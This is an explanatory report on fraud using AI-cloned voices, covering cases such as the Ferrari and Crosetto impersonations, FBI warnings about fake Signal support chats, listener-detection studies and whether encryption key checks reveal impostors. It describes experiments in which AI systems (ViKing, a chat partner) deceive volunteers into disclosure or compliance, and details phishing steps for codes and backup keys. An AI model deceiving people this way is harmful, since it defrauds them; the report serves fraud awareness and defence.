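Milan prosecutors are investigating two other frauds in which banks reported cloned voices. In one, a bank manager authorised about €24 million in transfers in May 2026, and investigators recovered some of the money in Barcelona. In the other, a smaller bank lost about €2 million, and investigators recovered some of it in Croatia. Investigators have not linked the three cases.

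### Attempts that failed at Ferrari, LastPass and WPP

In 2024, a fraudster posing as Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, asked one of the company's executives to prepare a large sum for a deal in China. According to Bloomberg's original report from July 2024, the fraudster sent WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number, then called in a convincing imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive asked the caller to name a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Bloomberg's *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation* (2025) reports that the call made the executive suspicious and that Ferrari lost nothing.

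Unlike the Arup meeting, this was a live conversation, and imitating Vigna's accent did not help the caller answer the Ferrari executive's question about the book. The executive had noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice, but the question was a much clearer test.

The password-manager company LastPass described a similar attempt in April 2024. An employee received calls, texts and at least one voicemail on WhatsApp from someone imitating the chief executive. The messages came outside the company's usual channels and the impersonator pressed for urgent action, so the employee ignored them and reported them to the security team.

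Fraudsters set up a WhatsApp account with a photo of Mark Read, chief executive of the advertising group WPP, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting. The Guardian reported in May 2024 that they played a cloned voice and YouTube footage in the meeting and asked a senior employee to set up a new business. The attempt failed, which Read attributed to the vigilance of WPP's staff.

LastPass published its own account of the attempt, and a company has more reason to publicise a fraud its staff stopped than one that succeeded. These examples show which checks can work, but not how often employees make them.

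### Officials' names and voices

In early 2025 fraudsters imitated Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to ask wealthy businesspeople for ransom money. ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) reports that the oil businessman Massimo Moratti and the families behind two large companies filed complaints. Of the three, only Moratti paid, sending about €1 million. Prosecutors later recovered nearly all of it, according to il Giornale.

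People posing as Crosetto's staff first made several calls. Then the supposed minister said that the government needed help to free journalists kidnapped in the Middle East and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay the money. An AI Incident Database entry quotes a defence ministry official who said that the fraudsters had "reproduced" the minister's voice. The calls also appeared to come from his staff's phone numbers. They were apparently ordinary phone calls, on which fraudsters can falsify the number the recipient sees.

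In mid-June 2025 someone created a false Signal account in the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and left voice and text messages for at least five people. They included three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable cited in Bloomberg's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025).

The impostor used a new account, and Signal's encryption would have worked normally throughout. The cable describes the voice and text messages as AI-generated, based on the department's own assessment, and suggests that the impostor wanted to manipulate the recipients. Voicemails leave a file that investigators can examine, but the Crosetto calls may not have left one.

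The FBI had already warned of a wider campaign in May 2025, when it announced that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since April. Its *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), published in December, moves the start back to at least 2023. Investigators seem to have found earlier cases, or connected cases they had treated as separate.

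According to the FBI, the first contact is usually an SMS about a subject the target knows well. The impostor almost immediately suggests moving to Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. In the sample message the FBI published, the sender proposes a Signal call and supplies a number. In the May warning, the FBI also described impostors who sent a malicious link on the pretext of changing platforms.

After the conversation moves to another channel, the impostor might discuss trade policy, propose a meeting with the president or tell the target that a company is considering them for its board. According to the FBI, the impostor then asks for a money transfer to a foreign bank, a copy of a passport, an introduction to someone else, or an authentication code that lets the impostor copy the target's contact list.

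The last two requests can lead an impostor to new victims. An impostor who has an official's contacts knows whom that official talks to, and one who controls the official's account can message those people from an account they already trust. A campaign that starts with new accounts can therefore move on to hijacked ones.

The FBI says the campaign used AI-generated voice messages but does not explain how it established this or give the number of victims or the total loss. It advises people to listen closely to tone and word choice, but warns that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one.

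### Fake support chats on Signal

Two FBI warnings from 2026 describe how people lose their messaging accounts without any voice cloning. One of them, *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts*, issued in March with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attributes a phishing campaign to hackers associated with Russian intelligence. The hackers concentrated on Signal and gained access to thousands of accounts worldwide. Their targets included current and former officials, military personnel, politicians and journalists. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing* reports that Dutch intelligence services had warned of the campaign the same month, after some government employees fell victim to it.

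The hackers posed as an automated support account and used two methods:

- To take over an account, they warned the target of suspicious activity and asked for a verification code and PIN. With these they could register the account on their own device, which locked the owner out.
- To link a device, they persuaded the target to follow a link or scan a QR code. This connected the hackers' device to the account while the owner's phone carried on working, so the owner had less reason to notice.

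In one of the fake support messages, the hackers asked for the code and then used Signal's own warning about sharing codes, telling the target not to give it to anyone, "Not even Signal employees."

By June the hackers were also asking for the Backup Recovery Key, which unlocks a saved copy of a user's messages, according to FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026). The first message told the target to turn on backups and copy the key, supposedly to avoid losing data. A second claimed that a synchronisation problem had put the account at risk and asked the target to paste the key into the chat.

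A target who did so gave the hackers past private and group messages and a way to take over the account. The key stays valid even if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number, so the victim has to generate a new key in the settings. This prevents future downloads with the old key, but the victim cannot take back a copy the hackers have already downloaded.

The FBI and CISA say the hackers broke neither the encryption nor the apps. The hackers apparently wanted intelligence, not money, but a fraudster could use the same access to imitate the account owner's writing or voice.

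### How investigators establish that a voice was cloned

In most of these cases, the main evidence for a clone is that the victim recognised the voice and the real person denied making contact. Together these facts are good evidence of impersonation but much weaker evidence of AI, because a human mimic or someone replaying real recordings could produce the same result.

Investigators can often rule out a replayed recording by what the message says. An old voice note is unlikely to name the sum, the recipient and the reason for a payment, so the father's messages suggest a clone or a mimic. The daughter's recordings apparently made the fake account convincing but did not contain the request. Police seem to have learned that her recordings were genuine by working out what the scammer had copied from the parent's phone.

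A transcript is usually not enough to distinguish a cloned voice from a human impersonator. Unlike an unrecorded call, a voice note leaves an audio file that a laboratory can test if the victim has kept it. But compression can remove some of the traces that detection software relies on.

Investigators can also look for the source material behind a fake. If a fake executive's face, clothes and background match a YouTube interview but the words don't, investigators have strong evidence of manipulation. Hong Kong police named YouTube as the source in the Arup case, and the senior inspector's slides trace the mining fraud to clips from the WhatsApp conversation. Both claims are more specific than saying that a voice sounded right, but neither AFP nor the slides give the evidence for them.

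The strongest proof of cloning would be finding both the reference clip and the finished audio on a suspect's computer or in an account with a voice-cloning company. Investigators usually need an arrest or the company's cooperation to get this evidence. Hong Kong police arrested six people in 2023, including the leader of a group that used deepfakes to apply for loans online, but neither Wen Wei Po nor il Giornale mentions such a find in the father or Fideuram cases. The published evidence therefore supports saying only that the voice in each case was probably cloned.

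### What case reports cannot show

Published cases are a poor guide to how often this fraud happens, because police and newspapers choose them for their large losses or new methods. The Standard's *Watch out 28 Hongkongers lose 650k in new WhatsApp scam wave* describes a more ordinary week, in which 28 hijacking scams cost victims an average of about HK$23,000 each. The mining-equipment fraud cost more than 200 times as much as all 28 together.

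Both failed and successful frauds can also go unreported. A person who hangs up on a suspicious caller may never tell anyone, and a company that loses money may prefer to keep quiet. The Fideuram fraud became public seven months after the transfers. The son in Hong Kong did not know he was a victim until the police told him, so other victims may also be unaware.

A case report also cannot establish whether the fraud would have worked without a cloned voice, since a hijacked account and a plausible story are enough to deceive many victims. In Hong Kong that week, a woman sent HK$130,000 to someone using her husband's hijacked account, and a tenant paid over HK$40,000 to a false landlord who offered a discount for paying three months' rent in advance. The Standard mentions no cloned voice in either case. Lo's *Hong Kong police warn WhatsApp scams on the rise* reports 131 WhatsApp scams in another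 week, most of them messages from supposed relatives or friends who urgently needed money.

The Arup case is the strongest sign that fake voices and faces made a difference, because the employee doubted the first message and stopped doubting after the meeting. The son in Hong Kong also believed the request because of the voice. It is harder to tell whether the voice made the difference at Fideuram, since Molesini had a message from his group's chief executive, a call from a lawyer he knew and a set of matching emails. Il Giornale considers the cloned voice a step up from earlier frauds on Italian companies, but notes that one of those cost the engineering group Maire Tecnimont €18 million.

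The table gives the stated grounds for believing that AI produced the voice in each case, whether or not those grounds are convincing.

| Case | Channel and account | Request and loss | Grounds for AI | What exposed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father, Hong Kong, 2026 | WhatsApp, hijacked | First HK$1m, over HK$10m lost in all | Son recognised voice and manner; police suspect AI | Police contacted the son |
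| Daughter, Hong Kong | WhatsApp, new contact on the parent's hijacked account | HK$200,000, no loss | None; real recordings | Bank employee suggested a call |
| Del Mastro, California, 2026 | Phone, unknown number | $5,400 lost | Mother recognised voice | Call to daughter, after payment |
| Mining equipment, Hong Kong, 2025 | WhatsApp, hijacked | HK$145m lost | Police trace the clone to clips in the chat | Victim realised after paying |
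| Investment company, Hong Kong, 2026 | Messaging app, hijacked | HK$12.2m lost | None reported | Not reported |
| Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | Video meeting, with WhatsApp and email in support | About HK$200m lost | Police trace the fakes to YouTube | Contact with headquarters, after payment |
| Fideuram, Italy, 2026 | WhatsApp, account type unclear; phone and email | €95m sent, €36m missing | Chairman recognised voice; real lawyer uninvolved | Internal controls, after payment |
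| Ferrari, 2024 | WhatsApp, new account, then a call | Large sum, no loss | Executive noticed a mechanical tone | Question about a book |
| LastPass, 2024 | WhatsApp, account type unclear | Urgent action, no loss | Company's assessment | Employee ignored and reported it |
| WPP, 2024 | WhatsApp, new account, then Teams | New business, no loss | Company's assessment | Staff vigilance |
| Crosetto, Italy, 2025 | Phone, apparently staff numbers | About €1m paid, nearly all recovered | Ministry official's statement | Not reported |
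| Rubio, 2025 | Signal, new account | Request and loss not reported | State Department cable | Not reported |
| US officials, since 2023 | SMS, then encrypted apps, mostly new accounts | Money, documents, codes; total loss unknown | FBI's assessment | Not reported |
| Fake support chats, 2026 | Mainly Signal, ending in hijacked accounts | Codes, PINs and backup keys; thousands of accounts | None; text messages | Not reported |

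## Experiments on hearing a clone and on complying with one

In many documented frauds, victims paid partly because they recognized a voice, and their recognition was also the main evidence of cloning. Experimenters can test how reliable such recognition is because they know which recordings are synthetic. Most play short clips to volunteers and count the correct answers. A few have let an AI system run a phone call or a chat and counted how many people did what it asked.

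### Whose voice it is and whether it is synthetic

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American volunteers with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. They then asked two groups of listeners different questions.

One group of 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be synthetic. The median listener answered "same" every time when both clips were genuine recordings of one person, and 83% of the time when one clip was genuine and the other was a clone of that person's voice. The median was 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not answering "same" to everything.

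The clones still had flaws. Only 27% of listeners accepted every clone they heard, while 59% accepted every genuine pair.

The other 300 people heard two real and two AI-generated examples, then listened to one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the genuine voices. Among these participants, 21% did no better than guessing on the clones.

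The clips Barrington and colleagues used averaged about five seconds. Longer clips helped listeners judge correctly whether a voice was real, but they also made listeners in the other group more likely to answer "same person". A longer voice note might therefore make Helen more likely to notice something artificial, but also more likely to think she is hearing Katie.

Helen's situation is closer to the test with pairs, because she wants to know whether the sobbing voice is her daughter's and has no particular reason to wonder whether it is synthetic. But the 80% figure comes from people comparing two clips of strangers' voices, and Helen has known Katie's voice for decades.

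### Separating sensitivity from suspicion

A figure such as 60.8% depends partly on how well listeners can tell clones from real voices and partly on how readily they say "AI". Someone who says "AI" every time will catch every clone without having heard any difference. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two using a pair of rates. The hit rate is the share of synthetic clips that listeners call AI, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine clips that they call AI. Sensitivity, written d', is then:

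d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% has a z of 0, 84% has a z of about 1, and 16% has a z of about −1. If listeners label real and synthetic voices "AI" equally often, the two terms cancel and d' is 0. A listener with a d' of 1 and no bias towards either answer is right about 69% of the time.

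In the ElevenLabs test, the hit rate was 60.8% (z = 0.274). Listeners correctly identified 67.4% of genuine voices, which leaves a false alarm rate of 32.6% (z = −0.451) for genuine voices they called AI. Subtracting the second z from the first gives 0.274 − (−0.451) = 0.725. Listeners could hear some difference, but not much. The calculation uses group averages, so it describes a typical listener only roughly.

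### An accuracy of 37.5%

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of scam calls instead of neutral sentences. Twenty-two Americans heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, eight synthetic and eight spoken by two men. The scripts concerned a compromised bank account, a tax problem, a lottery win and a game-show prize, each in a calm and an urgent version.

The listeners correctly identified an average of six clips, or 37.5%. The researchers report a d' of about zero and conclude that people did reliably worse than random guessing.

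Those results would contradict each other if listeners had only two answers to choose from. A d' of zero means that they label the same share of synthetic and genuine clips as AI. If that share is 30%, they are right about 30% of the synthetic clips and 70% of the genuine ones, which averages 50%, and any other share gives the same average. For listeners with no bias toward either answer, an accuracy of 37.5% would correspond to a d' of about −0.64, meaning they heard a difference but got the labels backwards.

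This is probably because listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers scored as wrong. Someone who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed the rest of the time would average 37.5% correct.

In the published results for each clip, 132 of the 352 answers were right and at least 147 named the wrong source, so at most 73 (21%) were "unsure". When listeners did choose between human and AI, they were therefore right between 42% and 47% of the time. That is still slightly worse than a coin toss, but much closer to a d' of zero than the overall score of 37.5% suggests, because that score counts "unsure" answers as wrong.

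The synthetic voices in this test were two stock voices from the service Play.ht, not clones of anyone. The test is therefore relevant to a fraudster who poses as an unknown bank employee and only has to sound human, but it doesn't show whether someone would mistake a clone for a relative. It also used only two synthetic and two human speakers, so one unusual voice could affect a quarter of the clips.

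Many listeners took pauses, "um" and strong emotion as signs of a human speaker, although Bhatti and colleagues had scripted the same hesitations for the human and synthetic voices. "Human" was the most common answer for all four urgent synthetic clips, but for only two of the four calm ones. Eight clips are too few to establish that urgency makes a synthetic voice more convincing, but if it does, a fraudster who sends a sobbing voice note would benefit.

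### Why the results range so widely

Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 papers on how well people detect synthetic speech. Accuracy ranged from 16% to 80%, with many results between 60% and 80%. The 16% result came from an unusually hard task, in which some clips mixed real and synthetic speech and listeners could also answer "partially fake". In a test of university students, accuracy was 42%.

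*What I See is What I Hear* (2026), which is outside the review, reports even higher accuracy. In its in-person test of 80 people with different levels of hearing, hard-of-hearing participants identified audio-only fakes with 90.0% accuracy, about the same as participants with full hearing.

Much of the variation comes from the software that made the fakes. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online listening game with fakes from 138 systems. Players spotted 76.8% of the fakes from one family of research systems but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. The ElevenLabs test found almost the same rate, 60.8%, with different voices and listeners. Commercial cloning costs as little as $5 a month, so about 61% is a better guide to how often people would spot a fraudster's fakes than an average that includes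 older systems.

Müller and Choong also compared their results with a 2021 version of the game. Players' accuracy on genuine speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%, while their accuracy on fakes had hardly changed (72.9% to 71.2%). The researchers conclude that people have begun to distrust real voices but have not become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

The table gives d' for both versions of the game and for two other tests, calculated from the published averages.

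| Test | Fakes called fake | Genuine clips called fake | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.73 |
| Gohsen and colleagues, audio only | 63% | 30% | 0.86 |
| Gohsen and colleagues, with video | 71% | 22% | 1.33 |

The drop in d' from 1.21 to 0.92 suggests that players had become both more suspicious and less able to tell fakes from genuine clips. If only their suspicion had grown, they would have caught more fakes as well as rejecting more genuine clips. At a false alarm rate of 35.9%, a d' of 1.21 gives a hit rate of about 80%, but the players' hit rate was 71.2%.

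The comparison has weaknesses, because the 2026 game used far more systems and at least some new genuine recordings. It also played hard-to-spot fakes more often than easy ones. Players volunteered, and most were fairly young.

In one experiment, distraction did not clearly make cloned voices harder to detect. Gohsen and colleagues asked 30 people aged 20 to 36 to tell clips of four newsreaders from clips of their clones. In one condition, they also watched a stream of digits and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. They were right 68% of the time without the digits and 66% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy rose to 75% when the same people later watched news footage that did not show the speaker. The researchers suggest that a second stimulus may help some people concentrate, though the participants had also had more practice by then.

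The digit task was easy, and 19 of the 30 participants found that it made the test no harder. It might resemble the distraction of cooking while listening to a voice note, but not the fear of a parent who believes their daughter is in danger.

Practice helps a little. In the online game, which gave feedback after every answer, accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% for players who had completed more than 15. But *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to cloned speech without improving their judgements.

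Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, found a similar gap. Their 47 participants tried to mark the synthetic parts of recordings and did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech. Yet they rated real and synthetic recordings differently on qualities such as expressiveness and clarity. People may therefore hear differences they don't know how to interpret.

### Clones of people the listener knows

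Most of these listeners were judging strangers or public figures. People close to the speaker have much more to compare a clone with, and Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that partners and friends may be harder to fool for this reason. Few experiments have tested this, and their results are mixed.

The review by Gohsen and colleagues includes a study in which Barnekow and colleagues cloned the voice of a university professor whom the participants knew. The participants recognised the clone as fake in only 37% of cases. As in the scam-call test, this figure is not directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing, because the five possible answers included "no idea". Even so, it gives little evidence that having attended someone's lectures helps much in recognising a clone of their voice.

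Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, reports preliminary results from 120 listeners in CREST's *Synthetic celebs, fabricated family*. The listeners identified 63% of synthetic clips of Donald Trump but about 73% of those of Linus Sebastian, who has a smaller following. McVean suggests that familiarity may make detection worse because a well-known voice brings to mind opinions about the person. For example, one listener decided that a clip must be genuine because the speaker was an "idiot".

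Two speakers are too few to show that familiarity was responsible, since Trump's voice may have been easier to clone convincingly. Knowing a politician from television is also different from knowing a relative. McVean plans to test clones of family and friends.

*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* describes an experiment in which researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of friends. Forty-seven of the speakers then rated clips of themselves and their friend, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. People who knew the speaker found the clones less trustworthy than the recordings, or about the same, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher.

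This is the best evidence that friends hear something strangers miss. The researchers suspect that cloning software moves accents and speaking styles towards a common norm, which fits King's observation about Scottish accents. But the participants were rating voices, not trying to detect an impostor. Someone who finds a friend's voice slightly less trustworthy than usual may assume the friend is tired or has a bad connection.

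Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, gave animated characters cloned voices of real people. In the study, 17 students heard a lecturer's voice, and 65 followers of two online content creators heard the creators' voices. The followers often noticed the resemblance but also remarked on differences from the original. The cloned voice did not bring their trust in the character significantly closer to their trust in the real person than an unfamiliar voice did. The character was a stiff cartoon figure, so they were unlikely to believe that the real person was speaking.

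The experiment closest to Helen's case is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025). In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person provided a voice for cloning and the other received a scam call that appeared to come from the first person's number. The researchers found the combination of the cloned voice and the familiar number "highly persuasive", and participants thought it would work especially well in a family emergency.

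The study had only 14 participants and relied on their descriptions of the experience, so it can't reliably estimate how many people would fall for such a call. It also can't separate the effect of the cloned voice from that of the known number. To do that, researchers would need to make some calls with the cloned voice from an unknown number and others with an unfamiliar voice from the known number.

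### Calls and chats run by AI

Recognising a synthetic voice is only part of resisting a fraud, because people may believe a caller and still refuse to help, or have doubts and help anyway. Two trials measured what people did.

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested ViKing, an automated telephone caller, on 240 people recruited online. Each participant played an employee of a fictitious company who had access to both sensitive and harmless information. ViKing then phoned them and tried to get the sensitive information.

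The comparison was between four groups that received increasingly detailed warnings about fraudulent calls:

- Across all four groups, 52% of participants gave away sensitive information.
- In the group without a warning, 77% did.
- In the group with the strongest warning, 33% did.

The difference of 44 percentage points between the last two groups is the most useful result, suggesting that a warning can prevent many disclosures but still leaves a substantial number. However, participants received their warning as part of the study, whereas real employees may have last been trained months before a fraudster calls.

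Figueiredo and colleagues say that their results cannot be extrapolated directly to the real world. The secrets were invented, so participants lost nothing by revealing them, and some may have thought that cooperating was part of the role. The trial had no human callers, so it doesn't show whether AI was better or worse than a person. ViKing also used ready-made voices and did not imitate anyone the participants knew.

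About 68% of participants found the conversation realistic, and those who did were more likely to give information away. The researchers estimated that each successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16. Even if real employees were far less cooperative, a fraudster could afford many failed calls.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, compared AI with people in WhatsApp text conversations. They were studying romance-baiting, in which fraudsters build an emotional relationship before proposing a false investment. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted for at least 15 minutes a day with each of two partners. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI system. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic, and the rules excluded voice notes and calls.

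On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for the request for money. Of the 22 volunteers, 46% complied with the AI partner and 18% with the human one, which corresponds to 10 and 4 people. The volunteers also trusted the AI partner more on a combined score from three questionnaires (p = 0.007, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if they trusted both partners equally). The gap was clearest for emotional trust, while the gap for reliability was small enough that it could be due to chance.

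Several volunteers described the AI partner as a good listener, and they sent it most of their messages. A few wondered whether it was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its explanations. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues think hindsight explains this, since people can reinterpret oddities once they know there was something to find.

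The difference in compliance is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Each volunteer received both requests, so the result of the right test depends on how many agreed to only one. If all four people who complied with the human partner also complied with the AI, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If none of them did, the p-value is about 0.18, which is not usually considered significant. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some people may have preferred one app.

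The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The researchers acknowledge that real fraudsters have more experience and stronger motives, so the trial does not show that AI would outperform a professional. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and the rest were mostly well educated. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking every day, whereas someone approached by a stranger on WhatsApp can stop replying.

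Interviews by the same researchers suggest that fraud organisations already combine people with AI. All 34 insiders they asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for instance to translate messages or draft replies. Face-swapped video calls were also routine. But the insiders said that experienced people, not software, took over when it was time to get the money, the stage that the app request was meant to represent.

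Neither trial tested real employees in their own workplaces or focused on older adults. Both support the claim that software can hold a persuasive conversation, but they involved strangers, and a family-emergency scam depends on an existing relationship.

### What laboratories leave out

Researchers cannot ethically frighten a mother by convincing her that her daughter is in danger, so they can only try something milder. Erscoi and Kinnunen used emotional priming, which had no overall effect on whether listeners detected synthetic speech, but this is weak evidence about panic. Fear may also affect what people do more than what they hear. Helen could suspect that a voice is fake and still pay, because ignoring a real emergency seems worse than losing £3,800. Bhatti and colleagues report that in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, a 2019 experiment with simulated scam calls, people often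 went along with the caller despite expressing suspicion.

Participants in listening tests usually know that some clips are fake, and often half of them are. Almost every voice note Helen has received from Katie's account was genuine, so she would need a much stronger reason to call one fake. Suppose her sensitivity matched the d' of 0.725 from the ElevenLabs test, and she wrongly doubted only one genuine voice note in twenty. The z of 5% is −1.645, and adding 0.725 gives −0.92, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 18%, so she would miss roughly four clones in five.

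That figure would be too pessimistic if knowing Katie's voice made Helen better than a stranger at telling it from a clone. But it shows why a hijacked account is so useful to a fraudster, since listeners who trust the account are less suspicious even if the clone is no better. Listeners would probably be more suspicious of a voice note from a new account, unless the story about a broken phone had already explained the number.

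**Earlier messages in the chat.** A listening test begins with the clip, whereas a fraudster can spend days preparing someone to hear it. The romance-baiting trial is the exception, and its volunteers readily forgave mistakes by a partner they had come to like. When the AI forgot a name or introduced itself twice, they accepted the excuse that it was forgetful. In a hijacked chat, the fraudster also gains access to years of real messages. That history can help a careful relative too, who can ask about shared experiences, as the Ferrari executive did with the book, while a volunteer judging a recorded clip can't ask questions.

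**The sound quality of voice notes.** Messaging apps compress voice notes, and people often play them through a phone's small speaker in a noisy place. Gohsen and colleagues played uncompressed audio through a laptop, while Barrington and colleagues used good-quality MP3 files and let listeners choose their own equipment. Poorer sound could hide the small flaws that reveal a clone. It also removes information about the speaker. According to *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices*, filtering a recording generally makes people worse at recognising voices they know.

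Yang and colleagues note that a real voice also varies with the speaker's emotions and the connection. If Katie really had called in tears from a borrowed phone, she would have sounded different from usual, so Helen could attribute the differences in a clone to distress or the phone. An experiment could measure this by sending relatives genuine and cloned recordings, calm and distressed, as ordinary WhatsApp voice notes.

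## What a verified encryption key proves

Messaging apps have for years offered a cryptographic check, which people might turn to if they can't rely on their ears to recognise a relative. Several companies have now automated it. But the check is meant to catch someone intercepting a conversation, which is a different problem from someone impersonating one of the people in it.

### How someone could swap a key

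Before Helen sends Katie her first message on Signal, Helen's phone downloads Katie's public key from Signal's server. The server keeps a directory that links each phone number or username to a key, and Helen has to trust that the key it supplies is Katie's. Someone who controlled the directory could supply their own key instead. They could then read or change Helen's message, encrypt it again with Katie's real key and pass it on without either woman noticing.

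This would be difficult. In *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, written for Signal, Yen (2026) says it would take either an outsider who got past the security of major cloud providers or a privileged insider who deliberately targeted an account. Fischer, Keil and colleagues (2025) point out in *If You Want to Encrypt It Really, Really Hardcore* that there is no public evidence that WhatsApp has ever tried it on its users.

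### Safety numbers

Signal gives each one-to-one chat a safety number calculated from the two users' keys. Like WhatsApp's 60-digit code, the number differs between the two phones if someone has swapped a key. The users can compare their numbers by scanning a QR code in person, or by sending or reading out the digits through another channel.

Signal also posts an alert in the chat when a safety number changes. If Helen had marked Katie's number as verified, she would have to approve the change before sending anything else. According to Signal's *What is a safety number?*, the most common reason for an alert is a new phone or a reinstalled app.

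On the same help page, Signal tells users that a safety number "does not verify anyone's identity," and later that if the numbers match, they can be sure they are communicating with the right person. Both statements hold only if Helen already knows who is showing her the other number. When the two meet in person, Helen can see that it is Katie. After that, an unchanged number shows that Katie's account still uses the key it had when they met.

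### Signal's automatic check

In August 2026 Signal introduced automatic key verification, which does not require the two users to meet or exchange codes. It relies on a log of the key directory. Signal adds an entry to the end of the log whenever someone registers, re-creates an account, or changes their phone number or username. Nobody can alter or remove an earlier entry without leaving evidence.

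Helen's phone can find Katie's key without reading the whole log. The search starts in the middle, uses the index there to work out which half contains Katie's entry, and repeats this with that half. Thirty steps are enough for a billion entries, because halving a billion thirty times leaves about one. Katie's phone can follow the same route, so it checks the same entries that Helen's search relies on. Signal's server runs the search but has to return the data it used, and each phone checks the result itself.

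A dishonest server could still keep two logs and show one to Helen and the other to Katie. To prevent this, outside auditors check that each new version of the log keeps everything in the previous one and adds a single entry, and then they sign it. Since they sign only one version of each entry, the server can't get valid signatures for both logs. Signal obscures the phone numbers and keys, so the auditors can check the log without learning whose they are.

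The outside auditors are the internet company Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits, and Signal runs a third auditor itself. Trail of Bits wrote its auditing software from scratch and does the work unpaid. According to the firm, the app requires all three auditors to have endorsed the log within the past seven days. A malicious server could therefore show people different logs for up to a week before their phones began to warn them.

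The auditors cannot tell whether a new key for Katie is hers, because a false entry added in the proper way looks like any other. Katie's app therefore checks her entry periodically. Helen has to start the check on Katie's key herself, from the safety number screen, and should repeat it now and then in case an attacker swaps the key and later restores the right one. Together these checks should eventually reveal a swapped key, but an attacker can use one until then.

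In *Signal and Ready to MINGLE*, Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul (2026) consider the small number of auditors a weakness, since an attacker could pressure or compromise them. They propose that phones attach a 119-byte summary of the log to some ordinary messages, so that users' phones can compare versions directly. In their simulation of 12,000 phones, this produced evidence of a split log within about five minutes, with only a fifth of the phones taking part. The proposal would make key swapping harder to hide but would not help Helen find out who is typing.

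### WhatsApp, Apple and Google

| Check | What it compares | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Signal's automatic key verification | The contact's key with an audited log | Taps a button for each contact |
| WhatsApp's key transparency | The key of the contact's main phone with an audited log | Opens the contact's encryption page |
| Apple's Contact Key Verification | The keys of the contact's devices with an auditable log | Turns the feature on |
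| Google's Key Verifier | The contact's key with the one on the contact's phone | Scans a QR code or compares numbers |

WhatsApp built its log three years before Signal did. In the design that WhatsApp (2023) published, opening a contact's encryption page checks both people's current keys, but users cannot view the history of their own key. Users still could not do this when Fischer and colleagues studied the feature. An attacker who restored the right key before anyone checked could therefore have escaped notice.

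Apple's feature also lets two people compare a code in person or on a FaceTime call, according to MacRumors' *iMessage Contact Key Verification Added in iOS 17.2 and macOS Sonoma 14.2* (2023). Once a user turns the feature on, warnings appear in the conversation.

Google promotes Key Verifier as protection against scammers who impersonate someone the user knows. That is reasonable for one kind of fraud, where the scammer has gained access to a contact's phone number, as in Android Authority's example. A fraudster who moved Katie's number to another phone would have a different key. Helen could detect the change if she had already scanned Katie's code in person, but otherwise she would have nothing to compare the new key with.

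### A new account passes the check

In the family-emergency scam, the account behind the broken-phone story has a valid key, and the directory correctly links that key to the account's number. If this happened on Signal and the fraudster had left the number discoverable, Helen could tap "Verify automatically" and see a green tick with the words "Encryption verified." The tick would be correct, because nobody is intercepting her conversation with the fraudster.

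Signal warns in *What is Automatic Key Verification?* that the check "does not verify real-world identity and does not prevent impersonation or account compromise." Yen likewise explains that the log shows which key belongs to a phone number or username, but not who controls it.

A failed check would not show that the contact is a fraudster either, because the feature is unavailable for many people who connected by username and can stop working when a contact changes their number. Helen would see much the same thing whether she was dealing with a careful fraudster or a friend who keeps her number private.

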